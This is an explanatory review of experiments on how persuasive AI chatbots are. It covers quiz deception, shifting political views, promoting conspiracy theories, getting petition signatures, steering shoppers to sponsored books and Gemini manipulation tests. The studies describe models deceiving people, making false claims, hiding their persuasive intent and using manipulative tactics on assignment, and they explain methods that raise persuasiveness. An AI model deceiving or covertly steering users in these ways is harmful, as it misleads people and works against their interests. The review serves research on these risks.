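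Compliance includes cases where people would have chosen the persuader's answer without being persuaded. Someone who already knows that Edvard Munch painted *The Scream* counts as compliant when the persuader argues for *The Scream*. This is easiest to correct for in the overall row. Persuaders argued for each answer about half the time, so a persuader with no influence would get about 50%. The humans scored 10 points above that baseline, and Claude scored 17.5 points above it.

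The quiz takers who worked alone make it possible to see the effect on accuracy. They got 70.2% of the questions right.

| Persuader argued for | Accuracy with Claude | Accuracy with a human |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 82.4% (12.2 points above working alone) | 78.0% (7.8 above) |
| The wrong answer | 55.1% (15.1 below) | 62.4% (7.8 below) |

People missed about three questions in ten when working alone, nearly four when a human argued for the wrong answers, and four and a half when Claude did. Even then, most people got most questions right.

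(When persuaders argued for the right answer, compliance was higher than accuracy because of the forecasts. Nobody knew the right answer in advance, so the researchers scored compliance by the recent trend and accuracy by what really happened. The two agreed on 14 of the 18 forecasts.)

Claude's advantage held up better in deception than in honest advice. When Liu and colleagues excluded the 12 questions that over 90% of people answered correctly on their own, Claude's lead in steering people to right answers fell to 2.7 points and was no longer significant. Its lead in steering them to wrong answers stayed close to 10 points, as compliance rose to 50% with Claude and 41% with human persuaders. One likely reason is that when people already get most answers right, a better persuader can lower their accuracy much more than raise it.

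Liu and colleagues also present the results as effects on earnings, since accurate quiz takers could win a bonus. Bad advice could cost an individual £10. But the number of bonuses was fixed in advance, so persuasion could change who won them but not the total paid to quiz takers. Each person also got a mix of honest and deceptive advice, and the effects of the two largely cancelled out. Averaging the two rows gives 69% accuracy with Claude and 70% with a human, almost the same as working alone.

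The advice made quiz takers more confident but, over the whole quiz, no more accurate. Average confidence was 66.5% among people working alone, 75.3% with a human persuader and 78.9% with Claude.

### The shrinking lead

On the first question, compliance was about 13 points higher with Claude than with a human. Compliance with Claude then fell by about one point per question while compliance with humans stayed flat, so Claude's lead was about 4 points by the tenth question. If the decline continued at that rate, the lead would disappear a few questions later, but it might not continue.

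The quiz takers didn't learn the correct answers until the end, but they could sometimes catch a lie on their own. Someone who knows that a chameleon isn't a bird has good reason, after reading a confident argument that it is, to doubt the persuader's next answer too. But the human persuaders lied just as often without losing influence, so the lies can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that a very confident style may backfire when the reader knows the claim is wrong.

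Repetition may also have played a part. Another Claude model, which the researchers used to code the conversations, counted an average of 5.3 repeated habits of phrasing per conversation from Claude and 3.1 from the humans. Simply believing the partner was an AI doesn't seem to have mattered much. About half the people with a human partner wrongly believed they were talking to an AI, and they complied about as often as those who guessed correctly, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference.

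Because of this decline, an experiment that measures only the first exchange could overstate a chatbot's later influence outside the laboratory, where people use the same chatbot repeatedly. But a real chatbot doesn't give bad advice on half of all questions, so users might have much less reason to become wary of it.

### DeepSeek and Claude

The revised 2026 version of the paper adds a follow-up with 559 Americans and a different model, the Chinese DeepSeek v3. The researchers replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. The follow-up had no human persuaders, only DeepSeek and a group working alone, so any comparison with humans has to use the persuaders from the first experiment.

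On the trivia and illusion questions, which both experiments used, the results were as follows:

| Persuader argued for | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek v3 | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either answer | 67.2% | 62.6% | 59.3% |
| The right answer | 94.0% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| The wrong answer | 40.0% | 34.7% | 28.2% |

Claude's lead over DeepSeek was significant overall (p = .011), but not for right or wrong answers separately. DeepSeek's overall lead over humans was about 3 points, a gap that chance could plausibly produce with groups of around 350 people, and participants weren't randomly assigned between experiments. The evidence that AI beats paid amateurs at this task therefore comes mainly from Claude. Claude was clearly more persuasive than humans and DeepSeek may have been, which is not enough to conclude that LLMs in general are.

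### Does sounding certain persuade people?

Liu and colleagues propose that the models did better because they sounded more certain. The researchers counted hedges such as "maybe" and "probably", boosters such as "very" and "really", and "maximizers" such as "absolutely", "completely" and "totally" in the chats. Humans hedged about 40% more often than the models, and the models used many more maximizers. The results for boosters were less consistent, perhaps because words like "so" and "right" have many other uses.

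The idea is plausible, because in a two-minute chat about a subject you know nothing about, your partner's confidence may be the best clue to whether you should believe them. A statistical analysis also linked the density of maximizers to the AI's advantage. But nobody randomly assigned persuaders to sound certain or uncertain, so something else that the models did differently could explain the link.

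One possible explanation for Claude's advantage is that it wrote more. The cleaned chat logs from the first experiment contain 9,027 messages from Claude, averaging 29 words, and 3,538 from the humans, averaging 13. The two groups had the same number of quiz takers, so Claude's partners received between five and six times as much text. The instructions called for at least two messages per question, but the humans sent about one. Counting maximizers, words like "absolutely", can't separate the effect of certainty from that of information, because a persuader who writes "definitely The Scream" and then describes the painting offers both. The certainty explanation also failed a later test, in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI used fewer maximizers than human persuaders and still persuaded people more.

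### Amateurs, small prizes and questions of fact

The humans sent few messages, which may also mean they weren't trying very hard. Their bonus was worth twice their basic pay, which Liu and colleagues reasonably consider an improvement on experiments that paid nothing for success. But only one persuader in seven could win it, so the bonus averaged about £1.40 per persuader. They had no training and had to type quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues later compared AI with several classes of human persuader, and modelled the pay of their least selected group, random panel members, on this study's scheme.

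The quiz also removed many of the reasons people usually have for sticking to a belief, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Most people have no stake in which painting Munch is famous for, and changing their answer doesn't put them at odds with their family or their party. The low stakes probably helped the human persuaders too, so they don't bias the comparison in an obvious direction, but they limit what we can infer about political or moral convictions from the size of the effect. Salvi's debates came closer to such convictions, and GPT-4's advantage there was weakest on the topics people felt most strongly about.

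The quiz had to ban web searches and AI tools to keep people from looking up the answers, so quiz takers who doubted Claude's story about HMS Endeavour had no way to check it. The researchers gave all participants the correct answers to the factual questions before they left, so a later survey could not have measured how long the false beliefs would have lasted without correction.

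## Chatbots that argue with voters

Two studies published on 4 December 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*, measured how far a conversation with a chatbot shifts political views. A third, from 2026, compared newer models with a campaign-style video. In all three, no human tried to persuade participants in conversation, so the results show how strongly AI can persuade, but not whether it persuades better than a human would in the same chat.

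### Three national elections

In the *Nature* study *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had voters chat with an AI that argued for one of the two main candidates in an upcoming election. The American experiment had 2,306 participants, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Participants rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 0–100 scale and explained it in writing, and the researchers gave the explanation to the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot a candidate to support and instructed it to be respectful and fact-based and to acknowledge the participant's views. Participants knew that it was an AI and that it would try to persuade them. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* reported that the chats lasted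 about six minutes.

The chatbots mainly moved people who had opposed their candidate. In conversations about policy, the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. Both figures come from Gabriela Czarnek, one of Lin's co-authors, in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. Waldron (2026), in Cornell University's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, gives the second figure as 1.51. Chatbots moved opponents much further, by about 10 points, among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles who took part shortly before their 2025 national elections.

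These are points on a preference scale, so they don't translate directly into votes. A Trump supporter who moves from 5 to 9 on a scale where 100 means full support for Harris will still vote for Trump. The small effect on people who already supported the chatbot's candidate is also hard to interpret, because someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points.

The American effect may have been smaller because people there had already made up their minds about both candidates. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, Argyle (2025) describes the American setting as highly polarised and points out that vote choice often resists change, while opinions on less prominent policies are probably more flexible. Other results from the study fit this explanation. Discussing a candidate's policies worked better than discussing their personality, and people who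 knew less about politics were easier to persuade, as Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reported. The largest shifts, 10 to 14 points, came from an experiment with about 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. In Salvi's debates, GPT-4 also did best on topics where people had weak opinions.

About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a *Nature* commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025). If that fraction held for the Harris chatbot, its effect would have shrunk from 3.9 points to about 1.3.

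The chatbots relied heavily on factual claims. When Lin and colleagues stopped the model from making such claims, its persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Most of the claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more false ones. The researchers checked the claims with an AI model whose judgements they had compared with those of professional fact-checkers, and politically balanced groups of laypeople confirmed the difference.

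Nobody has established why the difference exists. Gordon Pennycook, a senior author, noted that right-leaning social media users also share more inaccurate information than left-leaning ones, and models learn from what people write. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models have more information about one side. The chatbots made false claims even though the researchers had told them to stick to the facts, so a campaign that used one in good faith could still spread falsehoods.

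### Nineteen models and 707 issues

In the *Science* study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another. They ran three experiments with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. News reports usually give the sample as nearly 77,000 people, but the exact figure, 76,977, counts people once for each experiment they joined. There were 42,357 individual participants, still far more than in any other experiment on AI persuasion so far.

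Each participant rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a 0–100 scale, talked with one of 19 LLMs that argued for a set position, and then rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The LLMs argued for 707 positions, balanced between left and right. Participants could stop after two turns with full pay, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The average effect was 9.4 points.

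The "levers" in the title are things that a developer or campaign could change to make a chatbot more persuasive:

| Lever | Comparison | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| The developer's own post-training | GPT-4o from March 2025 against GPT-4o from August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising reply, open models | With against without | 2.3 |
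| Choosing the most promising reply, commercial models | With against without | 0.6 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | With against without | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Prompt | "Give facts and evidence" against "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | With against without information about the participant | 0.4 |

**Model size.** The researchers measured size by the number of calculations that went into a model's initial training, known as compute. The best-fitting line was

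effect ≈ a + 1.59 × log₁₀(compute)

where a is a constant. The logarithm means that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The most advanced models in the study had an effect of about 10.6 points, so the line predicts about 12.2 for a model with ten times their compute and 13.8 for one with a hundred times.

The relationship between size and persuasiveness was clearest among open models, which anyone can download and modify. Hackenburg and colleagues had given these models the same post-training, so it couldn't explain the differences between them. Among commercial models, size made no reliable difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 from Elon Musk's company xAI (9.1), although outside estimates suggest that GPT-4o is much smaller than either.

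The two versions of GPT-4o are the same size and, as far as outsiders know, differ only in their post-training. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, a bigger gain than the line predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. OpenAI doesn't disclose its methods, so outsiders can't say what caused the gain. It may not have been deliberate, since training a model to be more helpful or talkative could also make it more persuasive.

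Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to train models for persuasion themselves. They first used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Training on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment barely made the models more persuasive.

Their second method used a reward model, a separate model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a participant's opinion would change, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This added 2.3 points to the open models' baseline effect of 7.3. With the reward model, Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in that test, became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

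Commercial models gained much less, possibly because their drafts were so alike that the reward model had little to choose from. But the small model's result may matter more for misuse, because someone who runs an open model on their own computer doesn't have to get past a company's safeguards.

**Prompting.** Each chatbot received one of eight instructions. One told it only to be as persuasive as possible, and most of the others described a technique from research on political persuasion, such as telling stories or citing what other people believe. The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence, which raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

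Two techniques did worse than the simple instruction, moral reframing (tying a position to values the listener already holds) and deep canvassing (first drawing out the other person's views and listening to them). Hackenburg and colleagues tested LLMs using these techniques in writing, and they caution against applying the result to human persuaders. Part of the value of deep canvassing may come from feeling that another person has listened.

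Tailoring a chatbot's arguments to each voter, a common worry about AI propaganda, made them only slightly more persuasive in tests by Hackenburg and colleagues. The researchers tried three methods. One put the participant's initial rating and their reasons for it in the prompt. The other two also used nine further details, including age, education and party, either to fine-tune the chatbot or to help the reward model choose replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. According to Argyle, Lin and colleagues found no gain from personalisation.

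But even a chatbot given no information about a participant beforehand can respond to what the participant types. The experiments measured how much such information helps a chatbot that is already having a conversation, which may be less than it would help the writer of a leaflet.

Finally, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of combining all the factors that made chatbots more persuasive. They trained a statistical model to predict which combinations would work best, then looked at the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. The average effect was 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. These figures describe conversations selected from different models, because nobody built a single chatbot with these settings.

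The effects faded at about the same rate as in Lin's experiments. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original shift.

### More claims and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues think that most of the factors that made chatbots more persuasive did so by adding information to the conversation. They used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims each chatbot made, and its counts closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when prompted to give facts, and fewer than 10 with other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points of extra persuasion (0.23 to 0.38).

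The study randomly assigned the prompt each chatbot received, but not the number of claims it made, so the result doesn't show that adding one more fact to a conversation will move someone by 0.3 points. A prompt that produces more claims probably also produces longer and more authoritative replies, and any of these could explain the persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion was also uncertain, with a best estimate of 0.77 and an interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

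In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested the same information prompt on newer models in two experiments and found no overall benefit. The prompt's effect seemed to depend on the model. In the second experiment, it appeared to raise the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17 to 20 points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20 to 11. They measured the share of people who supported a policy, so these points aren't comparable with Hackenburg's.

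Chen and colleagues also had an AI rate how much each conversation used ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no relationship with attitude change. Suggesting a concrete action, such as signing a petition, was associated with larger shifts, and rebutting the participant was associated with smaller ones. But these strategies could easily be results of attitude change as well as causes of it, because chatbots adapt to the people they talk to. A chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is starting to agree, and has more to rebut when someone isn't.

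They also raise a reasonable objection to Lin's test. Forbidding a model to use facts might make its replies worse in general, which could explain part of the 78% fall in Poland. Together, the experiments suggest that a chatbot needs some evidence to be persuasive, and that adding more helps some models but not others.

On average, the claims in the *Science* study were fairly accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of the 466,769 claims as more accurate than inaccurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of human fact-checkers. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate:

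| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of claims rated accurate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations, open models | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

The information prompt similarly reduced the share of accurate claims, from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the two experiments that included it. In the 500 most persuasive conversations, chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, or roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation. Across all conversations, they made an average of 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, or roughly one per conversation.

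This pattern has two possible explanations. False claims might be more persuasive than true ones, because someone who invents facts can choose whichever would help most. Or a model that has to produce many claims might run out of true ones. David Rand, a senior author of both the *Nature* and *Science* papers, favours the second explanation.

The evidence mostly suggests that false claims don't help chatbots persuade people. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims, conversations with more false claims weren't more persuasive. They also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make things up, and it didn't become more persuasive. That test was weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Even if falsehoods don't add to persuasion, people still read them. A developer who trains a model only to be persuasive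 could unintentionally make it less truthful.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Most political issues have some true facts on both sides. Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because the evidence is usually much stronger on one side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An LLM then argued either for or against it. Fact-checks rated 91% of the theories false.

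The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. It raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points on a 0–100 scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The two effects weren't significantly different in size. The ordinary version of GPT-4o complied just as readily and had similar effects. Participants rated the chatbot as more informative and collaborative when it argued for the conspiracy, perhaps because it was agreeing with something they already half believed.

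Arguing against a theory did produce more large shifts, moving 16% of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when the chatbot argued in favour. The false beliefs were also easy to reverse. After a second conversation corrected the chatbot's false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start.

The third experiment used ordinary GPT-4o with an added instruction to use only accurate arguments. The increase in belief fell to 4.6 points, from 11.9 in the second experiment, while the reduction in belief stayed at about 11. This is compatible with the *Science* study's finding that false claims added no persuasive power, because a chatbot arguing for a tax cut can replace a false claim with a true one, while one arguing that the government controls people's behaviour through aircraft trails has few true claims to use. The instruction doesn't protect against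 someone who writes their own prompt, but a company could build something similar into its products. The researchers also tested GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, which almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

### A chat against a 43-second video

Waldron describes the Harris chatbot's effect on Trump voters as roughly four times that of traditional ads. That figure relies on earlier experiments with ads from the 2016 and 2020 elections, which involved different people in different circumstances. Chen, Kalla and Le instead compared a chatbot with a video in a single experiment in August 2025, randomly assigning Americans to chat with an AI, watch a human advocate on video, or watch an unrelated video. The chatbot and the advocate both argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents.

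The chatbots raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points compared with the unrelated video, and the advocate raised it by 13.5, so the chatbots' effect was 50% larger. When the same answers were analyzed on the original five-point scale, the effects were 0.57 and 0.42, and the chatbots' effect was 37% larger.

The researchers had planned a similar comparison on the minimum wage, but a technical fault left that video blank. They instead used a figure from one of their earlier studies, in which a human advocate had persuaded 9.7% of viewers to oppose a higher minimum wage. Adjusting it to match the new sample lowered it to 5.9%, compared with 13.6% for the chatbots. The adjustment removed more than a third of the effect, which shows how much the result depends on who is watching. Only the immigration comparison used random assignment.

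A second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models without a human video. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing opinion. On the minimum wage, where the estimates were most precise, the effects were 16.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14.5 for GPT-5, 13.6 for Google's Gemini 3 and 10.7 for Grok 4. Claude's lead over Grok is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences between Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini could be. All four models were better at moving people towards the left-wing position than the right-wing one. Since different people received each argument, this could be due to the participants as much as the models.

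Chen and colleagues conclude that AI now outperforms standard campaign ads. An earlier study by the same group, with an older Claude model, had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. For a campaign that has to choose between buying ads and running a chatbot, the new result is useful. But the chatbot and the video differed in several ways besides who was doing the persuading:

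- **Time.** The video lasted 43 seconds, while a chat could last up to 500.
- **Amount of argument.** The chatbots wrote a median of 614 words. Someone speaking at a normal pace of 150 words a minute would say about 110 words in 43 seconds.
- **Interaction.** A participant who worried about the cost to taxpayers could say so and get an answer. The advocate in the video could only repeat the same speech to everyone.
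- **Attention.** People had to read and reply to keep the chat going, but they could look away from the video.
- **Medium.** One was text and the other was a person on screen, whose voice or appearance might help or hurt.

Any of these could account for some or all of the chatbots' lead. The video looks impressive for its length, since it achieved two thirds of the chatbots' effect in less than a minute. Eight minutes of video probably wouldn't multiply that effect by ten, because later arguments tend to add less than earlier ones, but the experiment didn't test this.

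The *Science* study removed one of these differences by having an AI write both versions. Some participants read a 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of talking with the model. The messages moved them by 6.1 and 6.9 points, and conversations with the same models moved people about 50% more. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as proof that conversation is more persuasive than a static message. It is good evidence that the conversations worked better overall, but a nine-minute conversation also contains much more argument than 200 words, which may explain some of the gap. A smaller study by Argyle and colleagues had found no clear benefit from interaction.

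Researchers can tell whether AI is better than humans at persuading people in conversation only if humans have the same conversations, with the same time and incentive to do well. A canvasser who spent eight minutes answering a voter's objections might also beat a 43-second video. Sacha Altay, a psychologist quoted in Smithsonian magazine, said the effects in the *Nature* and *Science* papers resembled those of experts who talk to people one on one. Argyle called AI a "very good, but likely not superhuman, persuader about the average political issue". Neither study could support that comparison, because neither tested humans who tried to persuade people in the same kind of conversation.

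Hackenburg and colleagues suggested, based on their results on information, that AI might overtake even elite human persuaders because no human can produce so much information so quickly. They tested this prediction in 2026 with human experts in the same text conversations, including a condition that limited the AI to human message lengths and writing speeds. Velez and colleagues studied eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use to explore a separate question, whether anyone would spend nine minutes arguing with a political chatbot without being paid.

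## Whether AI conversations change what people do

A change of opinion is of limited use to campaigns and advertisers, who usually want people to vote, donate or buy something. In 2026, three groups of researchers tested whether people would act after talking with an AI, such as by signing a petition, choosing a book or giving up some of their pay, but none included a human persuader. The main evidence on whether AI is better than people at prompting action is a fundraising contest. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers in that contest.

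### Real petitions

For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both. The first had 8,000 participants in September 2025 and the second had 9,950 in March 2026.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions from British organisations, on subjects such as facial recognition, farmed pigs and child poverty. About 80% of participants then had a text conversation with a leading model, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to get them to sign without revealing that goal. The rest talked with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling. The average conversation lasted seven minutes.

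Afterwards, participants could sign the petition by opening a separate page, entering their name and email address, and agreeing to receive emails from the organisation. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

| Act | Experiment | Effect of the persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | First | +12.8 points |
| Signing the petition | Second | +19.7 points |
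| Leaving money raised in the study with the organisation instead of switching it to another charity | First | +11.3 points |
| Directing a 25p charity payment to the organisation | Second | +6.1 points |
| Donating from their own bonus | First | +4.9 points of the bonus (8p) |
| Clicking up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation | First | +2.3 clicks |

All of these effects were statistically significant, but the extra clicks came partly from the child poverty petition and were not significant without it. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* that about 21% of people signed without the persuasive conversation and about 40% signed with it, which fits the second experiment. Of every 100 people who had the conversation, about 20 signed who otherwise wouldn't have.

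Some of those 20 might have signed if anyone had asked them. The control group chatted about recycling or fluoride, while the AI in the other group described the petition and asked for a signature, which a human volunteer could also do. The researchers compared their effects with those in earlier petition experiments, including one with face-to-face canvassing, and found theirs similar or larger. But the earlier experiments involved different causes, countries and people.

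### Eight ways to get a signature

The second experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people in each group:

| Strategy | Instruction to the model | Effect on signing, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Use any or none of the strategies below | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Lead them from shared values to a stated intention to a pledge | 20.6 |
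| Emotional activation | Evoke empathy and moral outrage | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describe them as someone who acts on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have them imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Information about impact | Show how one person's action leads to measurable results | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
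| Information about the issue | Give facts and evidence about the cause | 16.2 |

With groups of this size, a difference of less than about 4 points between two strategies could easily be due to chance, so the order of the top three means little. The 7.5-point gap between the top and bottom strategies is less likely to be due to chance.

The strategy in last place was the information prompt that had worked best in the *Science* study of political opinions. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200, but the effects on signing were almost the same (12 and 13 points). In the second experiment, it was among the best strategies for increasing support but the worst for getting signatures. It still produced 16 extra signatures per 100 people, so giving people facts did lead them to act, but it had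 no advantage over the other approaches.

The likely reason is that the conversations changed opinions and signatures among different people. They mainly raised support among people who hadn't supported the petition, and signing among people who already had. Someone who already thinks pigs should have better lives doesn't need more evidence, but may never have acted on that view. Political scientists distinguish between persuading people and mobilising those who already agree. The researchers checked whether the pattern arose only because supporters had little room to move up the scale, and concluded that it didn't.

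### Do changes in opinion predict action?

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also tested whether the conversations that changed opinions most were the ones that produced the most signatures. For each version of the conversation, they estimated the effect on support for the petition (x) and the effect on signing (y). The correlation between the two is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

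where x̄ and ȳ are the averages across all versions. It would be 1 if the effects on signing rose exactly in line with the effects on support, and 0 if there were no linear relationship. The first experiment had 15 versions (five models with three kinds of prompt each) and a correlation of 0.05. The second had eight, one for each strategy, and a correlation of 0.18. Neither differed significantly from zero.

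Each data point here is a version of the conversation rather than a person. As with the leaflet ratings, even if people who liked a petition more were also more likely to sign it, that wouldn't show which version of the conversation gets the most signatures.

There may still be a real relationship that the experiments missed, for three reasons.

**There were few data points.** A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.47 to 0.55 in the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 in the second. With eight points, a correlation must be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant.

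**The effects were noisy.** Each x and y is an estimate, and random error in either makes the correlation look weaker:

observed r ≈ true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Reliability is the share of the variation between versions that is real rather than due to chance. In the second experiment, the statistic for differences in signing between strategies was 22.4, compared with about 7 expected by chance. This implies a reliability of roughly (22.4 − 7) / 22.4, or 0.69. Even if effects on opinion were measured perfectly, a true correlation of 0.6 between them and effects on signing would show up as about 0.5, and the experiment would probably not have detected it.

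The versions were similar in that all were conversations in which a strong model tried to get a signature. On average, the AI conversations raised both support and signing, so a comparison ranging from a dull leaflet to an excellent conversation might show a clear relationship between the two.

Even with so few data points, a very strong link between changing opinions and getting signatures would probably have been visible. In the same data, the versions that participants said they learned most from had the largest effects on support, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. The corresponding correlations with signing were −0.15 and −0.16. A moderate link therefore remains possible, but researchers can't assume that the model, prompt or human that changes opinions most will also be best at getting people to act.

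### Choosing a sponsored book

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), participants made a hypothetical choice between two products after an AI tried to steer them towards one. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used a more realistic choice. In that study, 2,012 American ebook readers picked a book from a catalogue of real Kindle titles, expecting to receive it, though because of a logistical problem they later got its price in cash. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

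One comparison group used an ordinary search page that moved sponsored books towards the top. Another used a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. The other three groups used a chatbot instructed to steer them towards the sponsored books.

| Shopping method | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
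| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot that hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of books a participant identified as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Salvi and colleagues emphasise that the persuasive chatbot achieved nearly three times the search page's rate. But the search page's rate, 22.4%, wasn't significantly above chance, so this compares the chatbot with a form of advertising that hardly worked. The rise from 26.8% to 61.2% is more informative, because both groups used a chatbot and only one chatbot was trying to persuade.

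The rate was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The published standard errors give a 95% interval from a reduction of about 12.5 points to an increase of about 1. The labelled and unlabelled versions also came from separate experiments. Labels may help somewhat, but most people who saw them still chose a sponsored book.

The chatbot worked partly by making the other books sound worse. It wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book and often described the alternatives flatly or added warnings about them. These two tactics were the strongest predictors of a sponsored choice. But the researchers didn't randomly assign tactics, so the people who received more warnings may have been easier to steer for other reasons.

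To test how much participants valued their choices, the researchers offered them $1 instead of the book. Only 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot created genuine conviction. The result does suggest that people valued the promoted books about as much as others valued their own picks, but most valued the book at less than a dollar, and people who care that little about which book they get are easy to steer. The chatbot also changed which book people chose without making them more likely to want a book.

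When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasive groups and 1 point in the search group. About 35% had kept the book at first, so a 5-point drop equals roughly one in seven of them.

### Manipulation in three countries

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested how Gemini 3 Pro affected people's decisions in several areas. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting fear or guilt.

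One group talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked with a model that had a hidden goal but was not allowed to deceive or invent misinformation. The comparison group flipped over cards with information that also favoured one side. This comparison is a harder test for the AI than the petition experiments, where the control group got no arguments.

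| Subject | Decision | Possible acts (US amounts) | Acts on which AI beat the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support or oppose a policy | Sign a petition; donate part of a $3 bonus | Petition |
| Finance | Divide a hypothetical $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one | Consult an adviser; invest a $1 bonus | Investment |
| Health | Choose between two food supplements | Consult an adviser; give up part of a bonus for a trial | Neither |

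The charities, funds and supplements didn't exist, but participants learned this only at the end.

Beliefs changed more reliably than behaviour. In policy and finance, both versions of the model were better than the cards at strengthening and reversing beliefs. In health, only the manipulative version reversed more beliefs than the cards did, and the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening them. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from focus groups, were unusually persuasive, so the model's weak result in health may be due as much to the cards as to the model itself.

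The petition result isn't fully separate from the change in beliefs. The researchers offered each participant a petition that matched their final opinion, and counted a signature as a success only if the petition also matched the AI's goal. The AI could therefore get more successes by changing opinions, without making anyone more willing to sign petitions.

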